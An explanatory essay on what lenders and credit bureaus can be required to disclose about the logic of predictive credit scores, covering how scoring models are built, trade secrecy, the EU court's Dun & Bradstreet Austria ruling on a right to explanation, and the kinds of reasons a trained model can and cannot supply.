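# Disclosing the logic of predictive scores: what regulators can require and what reasons machine learning can give

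## How predictive scores are made and who can see inside them

A predictive score is a number that ranks a person by a predicted outcome, such as the chance of not repaying a loan. Lenders use scores to decide whom to lend to and how much to charge. Citron and Pasquale's *The Scored Society* describes algorithms that also rate people as employees, tenants and customers. Most people encounter a score only through its effects, such as being refused a loan or charged more for it. Laws in the European Union and the United States give those people, or a regulator, some claim to learn the "logic" behind the score. How much they can learn depends on how the score was made and who holds each part of the scoring system.

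In the most familiar case, someone applies for a loan and the bank requests a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. The score affects whether the applicant gets the amount requested and on what terms, as a German state's data protection authority explains in a brochure for the public (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2021).

### What a score predicts

Every score predicts a specific outcome. The FICO score, the standard credit score in the United States, ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt within 24 months (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, *Scoring and Modeling*, 2024). *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of the corporation's manual for bank examiners that was written in 2007, also covers scores that predict bankruptcy, fraud, account closure and the revenue a new customer will bring in during the first twelve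 months. A bank that adds a revenue score to a risk score is ranking applicants partly by how much money they are likely to bring in, so an applicant who is told "your score was too low" may not have been judged unlikely to repay.

A score usually ranks people rather than giving the probability that they will default. To find the default rate for a score of 650, a lender has to check what share of past borrowers with about that score failed to repay. The same score can correspond to different default rates at two banks because their customers differ, so the FDIC expects each bank to do this conversion using its own records where it has enough of them.

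### Building a scoring model from past cases

A scoring model is the rule that turns a person's data into a score. An expert can write one by hand, but in credit, developers usually derive it from past cases. They start with training data, which are records of earlier borrowers and how their loans turned out. The FDIC's rule of thumb is a sample of at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Large bureaus use much larger samples. SCHUFA, the best-known German bureau, used about 6.7 million anonymised records, tracked over 15 months, for the procedure it introduced in 2001, according to Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre.

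Someone has to define "good" and "bad" accounts. One bank might count an account as bad once a payment is 90 days late, while another might use a different cutoff. Rejected applicants never got a loan, so they have no outcome to record. Developers fill the gap by assuming how these people would have behaved, a step known as reject inference. Some of the data behind a score can therefore be guesswork, but it is reasonable guesswork, because the alternative is to lend to people the bank expects to default to find out whether they do.

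Next the developer picks the inputs, the items of data about a person that the model will use. There may be hundreds of candidates, and the developer keeps only the more predictive ones. Past payment behaviour, current debt and time at the present address are standard inputs. SCHUFA also lists data about a person's addresses as a possible input to its industry scores.

A computer program then works out each input's weight, which is how much it should count. The German financial regulator BaFin names logistic regression as a typical method in bank lending. This method multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The program adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. SCHUFA uses logistic regression too, along with a newer method called gradient tree boosting. In this method, the program builds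 a small decision tree (a few yes/no questions that lead to a number), measures the errors in its predictions, builds another tree to correct them, and repeats this, often for hundreds of trees. The score comes from the sum of all the trees' numbers.

Trees and logistic regression differ in how they combine inputs, which matters a good deal for explanation. A tree can use card debt only for people who have missed a payment, so the effect of one input can depend on another without anyone having planned it. In logistic regression, that happens only if the developer adds a term for the combination.

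### The training procedure, the trained model and the decision rule

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) draws an "often overlooked" distinction between two algorithms that people lump together as "the algorithm". The "trainer" uses past data to produce the "screener", which scores each new applicant. Lending adds a further stage, in which the lender uses the score to make a decision.

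The training procedure covers the choice of outcome, candidate inputs, training data and learning method, and is typically completed long before the applicant applies. It produces the trained model, which is a formula or a set of decision trees with fixed weights. The decision rule determines what the lender does with the score. The simplest rule is a cut-off, the score below which the decision goes against the person, but the FDIC describes banks that use separate cut-offs for separate groups of customers, bands of scores within which an employee takes a second look, and grids that combine two scores.

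A bank sets the cut-off as a business decision, weighing the revenue from more approvals against the losses they bring. A bank that wants to grow can lower it. Two applicants with the same data and score can therefore get different decisions a few months apart, even though the model has not changed.

Anyone drafting a demand for disclosure needs to say which stage it concerns. A firm could in principle answer a request for "the algorithm" with the code of a standard learning method, which anyone can download and which reveals nothing about the applicant. The trained model would show how each input affected the score but not why the developer considered that input. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that bias is most likely to enter through earlier human choices about the outcome, the inputs and the sample, and they want the law to require firms to keep records of those choices.

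### An invented lender

A small example makes the stages concrete. An invented lender has a scoring model with three yes/no inputs, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no. A is a recent missed payment. B is a card balance above half the card's limit. C is a house move in the last year. The trained model is

Score = 700 − 40A − 40B − 10C − 60AB

and the decision rule is a cut-off of 620. One applicant has all three marks against them and scores 700 − 40 − 40 − 10 − 60 = 550. The lender refuses.

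In the last term, AB means A multiplied by B, which equals 1 only when both are present. A missed payment lowers the score by 40 points for someone with a low card balance and by 100 for someone with a high balance, because the last term takes off another 60. The effect of a high balance likewise depends on whether the applicant has missed a payment. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. With three yes/no inputs there are only eight kinds of applicant, so all the scores fit in a small table.

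| Payment and card record | No house move | House move |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 700 | 690 |
| Missed payment only | 660 | 650 |
| High balance only | 660 | 650 |
| Missed payment and high balance | 560 | 550 |

Only the bottom row falls below 620, so this lender accepts applicants who have only a missed payment or only a high balance, but refuses everyone who has both. Training would produce such a term if past borrowers with both problems had failed to repay far more often than the sum of the two separate effects would suggest.

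A scorecard, the traditional kind of scoring model, gives points for each input separately and adds them up, so it has no AB term. Interactions like this are much of what learned models add to a scorecard. They can make predictions more accurate, but they also make it harder to explain the effect of a single input, because the same missed payment lowers some people's scores by 40 points and others' by 100.

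The example assumes that the inputs are correct, but in practice they can be wrong. The FDIC notes that some banks have not reported card limits to the bureaus, and that a model may then use the highest balance ever drawn in place of the missing limit. Suppose a cardholder has a limit of 5,000 dollars, has never owed more than 1,200 and owes 900 now. The balance is 18 per cent of the true limit but 75 per cent of the substitute, so B changes from no to yes. Disclosing the formula alone would not reveal this error, because the applicant would also have to see the data.

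### Who holds each part, and why they keep it secret

Different companies hold the formula, the data and the cut-off used in a lending decision based on a FICO score. Fair Isaac Corporation owns the formula. According to FICO's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to investors, it does not collect or store the consumer data that go into the scores, apart from de-personalised data for developing products. Those consumer data are in the files of three national bureaus, Experian, TransUnion and Equifax, which sell the scores to lenders and pay Fair Isaac a fee. The lender holds the application form and the cut-off. The bureaus also jointly own a competitor, VantageScore. Its latest model accounted for about 6 per cent of new business at the mortgage financiers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the third quarter of 2026, according to *FICO loses ‘meaningful’ market share to VantageScore in the third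 quarter* (Kingsley, 2026). An American mortgage applicant may therefore have to ask which model produced the score before asking anything else about it.

In Germany, SCHUFA has both the data and the model, but it does not decide who gets a contract. SCHUFA says it cannot tell people what score they need because each provider decides that for itself, often using income information that SCHUFA never sees. The German consumer federation vzbv agrees in *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* that the company using the score sets the threshold. BaFin reports that some larger banks build their own models, though most bring in outside firms.

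A lender may not be able to see inside the model it relies on. The FDIC warns its examiners that vendors are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas, assumptions or code with the banks that buy from them, and offer reports by independent testers instead. A valid demand for disclosure can therefore reach a lender that has only the cut-off and the score to hand over.

The most obvious reason to keep a scoring model secret is competition. FICO protects its models, and the software that develops them, as trade secrets. The law protects a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, accept that firms can have valid competitive reasons for secrecy when they have invested substantially in a method. They add that the protection lasts only while the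 firm restricts access, so the law gives firms an incentive to withhold information. Outside lending, this secrecy can have severe consequences. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison partly because of his rating from COMPAS, a program that estimates the chance of reoffending. Loomis suspected that COMPAS used his sex as a factor, but its developer treated the way it weighed inputs as a trade secret, and the court refused him access. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, describes the case in *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017).

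Holders also fear that people who know the formula will game it by adjusting their data to suit it. This was SCHUFA's official reason for withholding its formula, according to Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022). In the University of Oldenburg's interview *Kenne kein anderes Land mit so strengem Datenschutz*, the legal scholar Jürgen Taeger says that firms would spring up to help insolvent customers improve their scores for a fee, and that the scores would become worthless. The argument is reasonable to some extent for inputs that a person can easily change, but much less so for the ones that matter most in credit. Someone who games the invented lender by paying bills on time and reducing a card balance has probably become a better risk, and Selbst and Barocas doubt that such changes count as gaming. SCHUFA has since moved to a score based on twelve criteria whose points people can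 add up themselves.

The remaining reason for secrecy is the privacy of the borrowers in the training data, which consist of thousands or millions of people's financial histories. FICO tells its investors that US privacy law limits the use and disclosure of such records. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the records but a poor one to withhold the weights, which in a model like the invented lender's are four numbers that don't identify anyone.

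How secret a scoring formula is also depends on who wants to see it. Pasquale's *The Credit Scoring Conundrum* calls the credit scoring formula "a trade secret, immune from scrutiny". That has often been roughly true for borrowers, but it is too strong for regulators, since SCHUFA reports that it has disclosed its procedures to the responsible data protection authority.

### Secret, inscrutable, unintuitive

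People who obtain a model may still not understand it. In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy, readers' lack of technical training, and the scale and workings of the models themselves. Selbst and Barocas adapted and extended her scheme. They argue that secrecy and the need for expertise are old problems that any bureaucracy can present, and that machine learning is different because its models can be inscrutable and "nonintuitive".

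A model is secret when its holder will not show it, and inscrutable when a reader who can see it still cannot follow it because the rules are too many, too complex and too entangled. Selbst and Barocas test for inscrutability by asking whether a person can simulate the model in their head, going from inputs to score. The invented lender's model passes easily because it fits in four lines and every "yes" lowers the score. It is harder to follow at one point, where the score drops by 40 points, or by 100 after a missed payment, if a card balance rises from 49 to 51 per cent of the limit. With 30 yes/no inputs instead of three, the model would have 435 pairs of inputs that might interact, and it could distinguish more than a billion different applicants. Publishing every weight of such a model would end the secrecy, but most readers would still not understand how it works.

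Kleinberg and colleagues go further and hold that nobody can determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code; one has to run it. That is true of programs in general, but not of a formula as short as the invented lender's. They are optimistic about what running a model can reveal, because someone with access can enter an applicant, change one input and compare the scores as often as they like. Nobody can do that with a loan officer. Inscrutability is therefore less of a barrier to an investigator who can run the model than to someone who can only read its code.

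Unintuitiveness is a separate problem, in which the reader can follow a rule but cannot see why it should hold. (Selbst and Barocas prefer "nonintuitive" because they think "unintuitive" suggests something that makes sense once explained, and they mean relationships that intuition cannot help with.) Input C is a mild case. The applicant can see that moving house lowered the score by ten points, but cannot tell from the formula whether moving strains a budget, tends to accompany a divorce or a lost job, or merely happened to coincide with missed repayments in the lender's past cases. A clearer description of the model would not help, since the description is already complete. The applicant lacks an explanation of why the rule is what it is, and Selbst and Barocas look for one in the process by which the developer built the model.

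## What "the logic" of a scoring system can mean

The invented lender's formula does not explain the house move. Whether the formula would satisfy a demand for the "logic" of the score depends on what "logic" means, and people who make such demands often don't define it. Citron and Pasquale, two American law professors, wrote in a 2014 article that ideally "the logics of predictive scoring systems should be open to public inspection", but they did not define "logics". Elsewhere in the article they complain that scorers refuse to reveal the "method and logic" of their systems, which suggests that the logic is something more than the method.

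Citron and Pasquale are clearer in their detailed proposals, which divide scoring into four steps (gathering data, calculating the score, passing it on and using it) and call for different rights at each. Ideally, they would make the calculation public. They want the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to have the data sets, the source code and the programmers' notes on the variables and correlations in the model. FTC technologists would test the systems on hypothetical people, usually twice a year, to look for bias and arbitrary results. As evidence of arbitrariness, they cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29 per cent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three credit bureaus. Such gaps could come from different formulas or from different records about the same person, and an investigator would need access to both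 the formulas and the records to find out which.

Citron and Pasquale want scored people to see all the data about them and to have a fair chance to challenge the result. An audit trail, a record of the inferences behind each prediction, would show them what led to the score. Citron and Pasquale also propose software that lets people try out changes to their credit history. In their example, a woman has a bill that is thirty days overdue. She can take out a very expensive payday loan now, or work overtime and pay in forty days. If leaving the bill unpaid for sixty days would lower her score by 100 points, she might take the loan, but if it would lower it by only five, she would probably wait. They accept that a bureau may not know how it will score something next year, and suggest running her choice through old versions of the software instead.

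Citron and Pasquale's most ambitious demand is that the public be able to inspect the logic. They would give this up if scorers could show that publicity does harm, but they would still insist on access for the FTC and for outside experts with a duty of confidentiality.

Zarsky (2014), in *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society*, replied that scoring raises real concerns about discrimination but that society should not abandon it, because scoring done properly might even help reduce discrimination. Citron and Pasquale answered that discrimination was only one of their reasons for criticising scoring. This matters for disclosure because the purpose of a disclosure affects what it needs to include. An agency that suspects a model of treating women worse than men can run it on many people's data and compare the results, without publishing anything. But a statistic about women in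 general is little help to a woman who wants to contest her own refusal, because she needs to know what counted against her.

### Five answers to the same demand

Suppose the applicant with all three marks against her asks the invented lender that refused her to "disclose the logic of your scoring system". The lender could answer truthfully in at least five ways. The new figures below are also invented.

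| What the lender takes "logic" to mean | What it could write back |
|---|---|
| The code and formula | Score = 700 − 40A − 40B − 10C − 60AB. We refuse anyone below 620. |
| The training method and objective | We took the records of 20,000 past borrowers, counted a loan as bad once a payment was 90 days late, and had a program choose the weights that best separated bad loans from good ones. |
| The inputs and their general weight | We look at missed payments, card balances and house moves. On average, a missed payment costs 52 points, a high balance 46 and a house move 10. |
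| The reasons for this applicant's score | You scored 550. Your missed payment and high card balance together cost you 140 points, and your house move cost you 10. |
| The grounds for using these inputs | Past borrowers with both a missed payment and a high balance failed to repay six times as often as borrowers with neither. We think it is fair to judge people on how they have used credit. |

The applicant can recalculate her score from the formula and her data if the lender also tells her what the letters in the formula stand for. Otherwise she cannot tell which letter concerns her card.

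The description of the training method would be the same for every applicant. It would help someone who doubts that 90 days is a sensible definition of a bad loan, or that borrowers from five years ago resemble today's. But the applicant could not use it to work out why the lender refused her.

The general weights depend on who else applies. If one applicant in five has a high balance, and so would lose the extra 60 points for the combination, a missed payment lowers the score by an average of 40 + 60 × 0.2 = 52 points. In a recession, when perhaps half of applicants have high balances, the average rises to 70 points, even though the formula has not changed. (The 46 points for a high balance are likewise based on one applicant in ten having missed a payment.) The lender's figure of 52 points is correct as an average but badly misleading for the applicant who asked, because without the missed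 payment she would have scored 650, which is 100 points higher.

To contest the decision, she most needs the reasons for her own score. If the missed payment was her bank's mistake, correcting it would bring her above the cut-off of 620. If the house move was recorded by mistake, correcting it would raise her score only to 560, and the lender would still refuse her. Even giving these reasons involves a choice, because the last 60 of the 140 points arise only from the two problems together, and there is no obvious way to divide them.

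Only the last answer gives the reasons for counting a factor in the score. Citron and Pasquale describe a credit card company that rated customers as worse risks for using their cards to pay for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs. A customer who knew exactly how many points they had lost for the counselling could still reasonably ask why it should count at all.

A lender that wants to reveal as little as possible can answer by describing the training method, which sounds thorough but is of almost no use to the applicant.

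### A ten-euro phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, had to decide what "logic" means. A mobile phone operator had refused to sign or extend a contract for 10 euros a month with a woman the Court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough.

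CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Court had held that a bureau's score can itself be such a decision if another company draws strongly on it. CK could therefore direct her demand to the bureau.

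The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK the information. The bureau challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her, and lost in October 2019. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in calculating her score, but the court found that she could not understand from this how it had reached the score. Knowing that the weights were equal does not reveal how many points each item earned her, and two people scored with the same weights can get very different scores.

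Although CK had won, Dun & Bradstreet sent her no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had done enough. CK then sued in the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to work out exactly what the bureau must hand over.

Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK a score that indicated very good credit standing, yet its assessment had led the operator to conclude that she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Vienna court saw clear signs that the bureau's information was factually wrong.

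The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of the minimum that Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose:

- the personal data it had used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in a certain age band gets the same points.

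The expert also wanted CK to be able to check these answers, and so asked for a list of scores that the bureau had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, describes the request differently, as one for at least 25 comparable cases from the same period, not anonymised. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who gives an independent opinion before the judges rule.

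The invented lender shows why the expert wanted other people's scores. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that everyone starts at 700 and that its three inputs have equal weight. This is false, but it fits her own score, since three deductions of 50 points make 550. She could expose the falsehood with two other people's scores: 660 for someone with only a missed payment, and 690 for someone with only a house move. Equal weights would have given both of them 650.

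But CK would then see other people's personal data, so the Vienna court asked whether a court or authority could examine such material on her behalf. It also asked whether she was entitled to a long list of items, including the inputs, their sources, their influence on the rating, and why she had received this particular rating. Together, these items touch on most of the meanings that "logic" can have.

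### How the Court read the word

The Court of Justice of the European Union began with the ambiguity of the phrase "logic involved", which it held can cover "a wide range of 'logics'". It pointed to other language versions of the GDPR, such as the Czech, which uses a word that translates as "procedure", and the Polish, which uses one that translates as "principles". The word "meaningful" also varies between versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasise usefulness, the Romanian one relevance, and the Spanish and Polish ones importance, while the English and German words can mean both that information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a result, such as a credit profile.

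That definition is broad, and the Court narrowed it based on the information's purpose. The GDPR lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

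The explanation therefore has to be short and intelligible. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out both "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" and a detailed description of every step. A company cannot refuse to explain its system because it is complex, and people must be able to understand which of their data the system used. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call such a statement a counterfactual.

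On the two conflicting scores, the Court also said CK could use her right of access to obtain the profile Dun & Bradstreet made for the phone operator, if the bureau had never given it to her. If the two results did differ, the bureau would have to explain the difference as part of the "logic".

The Court ruled that if a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance. According to heise online's *ECJ*, a German news report on the judgment, Austria will have to repeal or amend the provision. The authority or court may still show the person less than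 they asked for, but secrecy should not lead to a refusal of all information.

### The argument over a right to explanation

The ruling superseded an academic dispute about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation at all. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it gave people no right to an explanation of a particular decision. They had a good textual argument. Article 22, on automated decisions, mentions human intervention, the chance to express a view and the chance to contest the decision. An "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding on its own. Selbst and Powles replied that "meaningful information" had to be information a person could use, and that this amounted to a right to explanation.

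In 2018, Edwards and Veale asked whether people could learn only how a system worked in general or also why it had reached a specific decision. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, reviewed the debate shortly before the judgment and found theories that based the right on four articles and the recital.

The Court of Justice of the European Union used recital 71 to interpret Article 15 and found "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The older papers are still useful on what explanations can achieve, but they no longer support the claim that the right doesn't exist.

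### Which answers the ruling requires

The Court said that a complex formula on its own is not an explanation, but it did not say that people may never have the formula. Lawyers have read this in different ways. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, summarises the judgment as requiring "detailed information on the data and formulas". This is hard to reconcile with the official guidelines the Court cited with approval, which do not require companies to disclose the full algorithm. However, the Court's objection to long, unintelligible disclosures would hardly apply to a formula as simple as the invented lender's. That formula fits on one line, and with definitions of A, B and C it would still be shorter than most letters explaining it.

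The ruling probably does not cover the training method. The Court refers to how a company used the person's own data to obtain a result, whereas training uses other people's data. The Vienna court had asked specifically about the origin of the inputs and parameters, but the judges did not answer that question separately. Someone who wants to know how a bureau defined a "bad" account would do better to use another legal basis.

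A company must identify the personal data it used, but it is less clear whether it must also disclose general weights. In the SCHUFA case, another Advocate General, Pikamäe, had said that companies should generally disclose the factors and "their respective weight on an aggregate level". Richard de la Tour quoted this and broadly agreed. The judges did not repeat Pikamäe's statement, so a bureau could argue that it only has to tell people which changes to their data would have altered the result.

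The ruling is strongest on the reasons for an individual result, but it leaves companies considerable discretion over which reasons to give. The invented lender could truthfully tell the applicant that her application would have succeeded without the missed payment, and leave out that a lower card balance would have had the same effect. She can't undo the missed payment, but she might be able to pay down the card this month. The Court did not say how many such changes a company must mention, or which ones.

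The grounds for using an input are the least certain to count as part of "the logic". Under the guidelines that the Court cites, companies should explain "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in reaching a decision. Because of the "or", a company can list its criteria without giving a rationale. The judgment does not expressly require Dun & Bradstreet to show that a customer's age or sex predicts unpaid phone bills, or that using either is acceptable. A national court could stretch the word "principles" to cover this, but that would go further than the Court did.

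It is also unclear how anyone can tell whether an explanation is true. Richard de la Tour wanted people to receive enough information to confirm an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. AlgoSoc pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the demand for a short, plain explanation, especially when the model is complicated, and thought that such a test could push companies towards simpler models for important decisions. The judges did not adopt the test. An explanation still has to describe what the company "actually applied", so a false one would breach the GDPR, but the person who receives it may have no way of knowing whether it is true. CK had reason to be suspicious only because the refusal came with a very good score. German courts have since begun to apply the ruling, and they have to settle these questions themselves.

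### Drafting the demand

Anyone drafting a demand can avoid much of this uncertainty by saying what they want instead of relying on the word "logic". Five decisions are worth making first.

1. Decide on the object: the formula, the training record, the inputs and their weights, the reasons for a result or the grounds for using an input. It is fine to ask for several, but each needs its own sentence, or the holder can answer the easiest one. The demand should also identify the decision, its date and the company that received the score. CK's experience shows that a bureau may otherwise supply a different score from the one that did the damage.
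2. Decide who will read the answer. A regulator with technical staff can use a working copy of the model, while most applicants need a page of plain sentences. If the holder objects that the material is secret, someone covered by the GDPR can insist that it go to the authority or a court.
3. State the purpose. Someone who wants to correct a wrong record needs the data, and someone who wants to do better next time needs to know which changes would help. An investigator looking for discrimination needs results for many people.
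4. Set the level of detail. "Card balance" is a vague answer. "Balance above half the card's limit, or above half the highest past balance if we do not know the limit" is one that the applicant can check.
5. Say whether the demand concerns one case or all cases. The invented lender could otherwise answer a question about a refusal with the average cost of a missed payment, 52 points, when it had cost this applicant 100.

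The refused applicant might therefore write: "Please send me the data about me that you used on 3 March, the score you calculated from them and the cut-off you applied. Tell me how many points I lost on each item, including any points that depend on two items together, and list every change that would have brought me up to the cut-off on its own."

A regulator investigating the same lender might write: "Please give us a runnable copy of the model you used between January and June, a definition of every input, and the rule for filling in missing values. Include your records of how you defined a bad loan, which inputs you considered and rejected, and what evidence you had for using house moves."

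## Which reasons a trained model contains and which must be sought elsewhere

In its letter, the regulator asks the lender for a working copy of its model and, separately, for its evidence for using house moves. The regulator needs both because it can find out why a person's score was low by running the model, but it can't extract from the model the evidence that a house move should lower anyone's score.

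"Reason" can mean at least six things here. The table shows how the invented lender might state each one to the applicant it refused, who has a missed payment, a high card balance and a recent house move.

| Kind of reason | Answer for the refused applicant | Where to look | Why there |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the calculation runs | "700 − 40 − 40 − 10 − 60 = 550, and we refuse anyone below 620." | The trained model and the decision rule | The model is this calculation |
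| Contributing factors | "Your missed payment and high balance together cost you 140 points, and your house move cost you 10." | The model, run on her data and on a comparison case | A contribution is a difference between scores |
| Counterfactuals | "Without the missed payment you would have scored 650, and we would have accepted you." | The model, run on altered data, and the cut-off | Anyone who can run the model can try the change |
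| Evidential reasons | "Past borrowers with both problems failed to repay six times as often as borrowers with neither." | The training data | Training turns the records into weights and leaves the counts behind |
| Causal reasons | "We do not know whether a high balance makes people default or is just common among people already in trouble." | Experiments, or studies that imitate them | Past records show what happened together, but not what would have happened otherwise |
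| Justification | "We think it is fair to judge people on how they have used credit, and our credit committee approved the rule." | Design records and the people answerable for the policy | Someone has to decide what is acceptable |

These are easy to confuse. The lender's earlier grounds for using these inputs combined an evidential reason (six times as often) with a justification (it is fair), and the first could be true even if the second were wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly sorts explanations into factual, normative, actionable and institutional ones, and warns that giving one kind does not automatically supply the others. An institutional explanation names the person who approved the judgment and whoever supervises it. It belongs with the justification because the applicant can learn from it whom to argue with.

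### What the model and its training data can show

The calculation, the contributing factors and the counterfactuals are facts about the scoring model, so anyone who can run it can work them out. Measuring the contributing factors also requires choosing a baseline to compare the applicant with. The 140 and 10 points compare the applicant with someone who has no marks against them. Comparing with an average applicant would give smaller numbers.

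These facts are about the score rather than the borrower. "If you hadn't moved house, you would have scored 560" is true because of the scoring formula, and would still be true if moving house had nothing to do with repaying loans.

A contributing factor need not even be an evidential reason. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) reviews results in which popular attribution methods, which divide a score among its inputs, systematically gave importance to inputs unrelated to the outcome. This can happen even with a sensible model. Suppose that only long-standing card debt predicts default, but the lender records the whole balance, which includes the current month's shopping. The best model will subtract the month's shopping from the balance, so someone who owes 3,000 dollars, 2,000 of it from this month, counts as owing 1,000. For a given balance, more shopping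 therefore leads to a higher score. An attribution method would correctly list shopping as a contributing factor, although people who shop more are no more likely to repay than anyone else.

The evidential reasons are in the training data. Nobody can work out from the ten points for a house move how many past borrowers had moved or how many of those defaulted. Fifty movers could have produced the same weight as 50,000. Some of the movers may have been rejected applicants whose behaviour the developer had to guess. To judge the evidence, an applicant or regulator needs the counts, which the lender can usually supply without identifying anyone.

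### House moves and lost jobs

Even complete counts may not reveal a cause. Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers, 1,000 of whom had lost their jobs shortly before they applied. Losing a job made people much more likely to default and led many to move somewhere cheaper. Moving itself had no effect on repayment.

| Past borrowers | Number | Failed to repay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
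| Lost job, moved house | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| Lost job, did not move | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Kept job, moved house | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Kept job, did not move | 8,100 | 405 | 5% |

The lender never asked about lost jobs, so it knows only who moved. Of the 1,500 movers, 285 failed to repay, or 19 per cent. Of the 8,500 others, 565 failed, or 6.6 per cent. Movers were nearly three times as likely to default, and any competent training procedure will count a move heavily against an applicant. On a scale where 20 points double the odds of repaying, logistic regression would take off about 34 points. (The odds were 14 to 1 for people who had not moved and 4.3 to 1 for movers. The first figure is 3.3 times the second, which is about 1.7 doublings.)

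Suppose another lender also recorded 285 defaults among 1,500 movers and 565 among 8,500 others, but there moving led to default by using up borrowers' savings. The same program would turn these records into the same model, with 34 points off for a move. An investigator could read both formulas and run both models on every possible applicant without finding any difference.

An experiment would show whether job loss or moving causes the defaults. Researchers could take 1,500 people who plan to move and persuade a random half to stay. If job loss is the cause, about 143 of the 750 people in each half will default. If moving is the cause, only about 50 of the 750 who stay will default. No lender is likely to run this experiment, but researchers can sometimes find a substitute, such as studying tenants who had to move because their landlord sold the building.

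Better records would help too. If the lender had asked about jobs, it would have found that movers defaulted no more often than other people with the same job history, and the weight for moving would have dropped to zero. But the lender would first have had to suspect job loss, and some other unrecorded cause, such as illness, might have led to the job loss.

The lender can rank applicants without knowing why movers default more often, as long as people keep moving for the same reasons. The cause matters more to the applicant. If it is job loss, cancelling a move would raise her score by 34 points without making her any more likely to repay. The lender also treats every mover as a 19 per cent risk, although 900 of the 1,500 movers had kept their jobs and only 5 per cent of those 900 defaulted.

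### Motives and good reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* first distinguishes two types of reasons. Normative reasons favour or justify an action in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer. Motivating reasons guide the person acting, who takes them to favour the action. Some philosophers add explanatory reasons, which explain what someone did whether or not the person had them in mind.

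A single fact can play more than one of these roles. In an example from Alvarez (2008), someone's need for iron is both their motive for eating more spinach and a good reason to do it. But a reason can also explain an action without justifying it. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Galahad, whose false beliefs and crazy desires explain why he is doing something wholly pointless, though nothing justifies it.

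Suppose a tired loan officer misreads a payslip and refuses a loan to a woman who earns plenty. His tiredness helps explain the refusal. His motive is that, as he believes, she earns too little. There is no good reason to refuse her, because she could easily repay the loan.

The calculation, the contributing factors and the counterfactuals give explanatory reasons for a score. Evidential and causal reasons concern borrowers and how they repay, so an impartial observer would want to consider them. They can become normative reasons if it is acceptable to act on them, and a justification is an argument that it is. Motivating reasons have no row in the table because a fitted statistical model has no motives. Its formula only multiplies and adds, and nothing in it represents the aim of avoiding bad loans or the belief that a missed payment is a reason not to lend. The loan officer has a motive,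 though he may lie about it or be mistaken about it. In automated scoring, the motives belong to the developer who kept house moves in the model and the manager who set the cut-off at 620.

Those people, and any staff who can overrule the score, still have to answer for the result. In a 2022 article, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues examine a case in which a person disagrees with the AI system advising them, and argue that explanations that give reasons suit such a person especially well. A loan officer who is told only that the score is 550 has nothing to weigh against her own judgment. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues go further and argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by practical reasons of its own. Their argument starts from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well. It may have some force for systems that plan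 and pursue goals, or for language models that state their reasons. It adds nothing for a scoring formula, because "the model wanted to avoid a loss" would not help anyone understand or contest the 550.

### The argument that explanations are not enough

*Explanation, Justification, and Responsibility* (2023), a talk abstract from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, proposes using explanation techniques for justification. These techniques can supply part of a justification. Suppose a lender writes, "We refused you largely because of your missed payment, and it is fair to hold missed payments against people." Running the model can confirm that the missed payment largely accounts for the refusal, but it can't show whether holding missed payments against people is fair.

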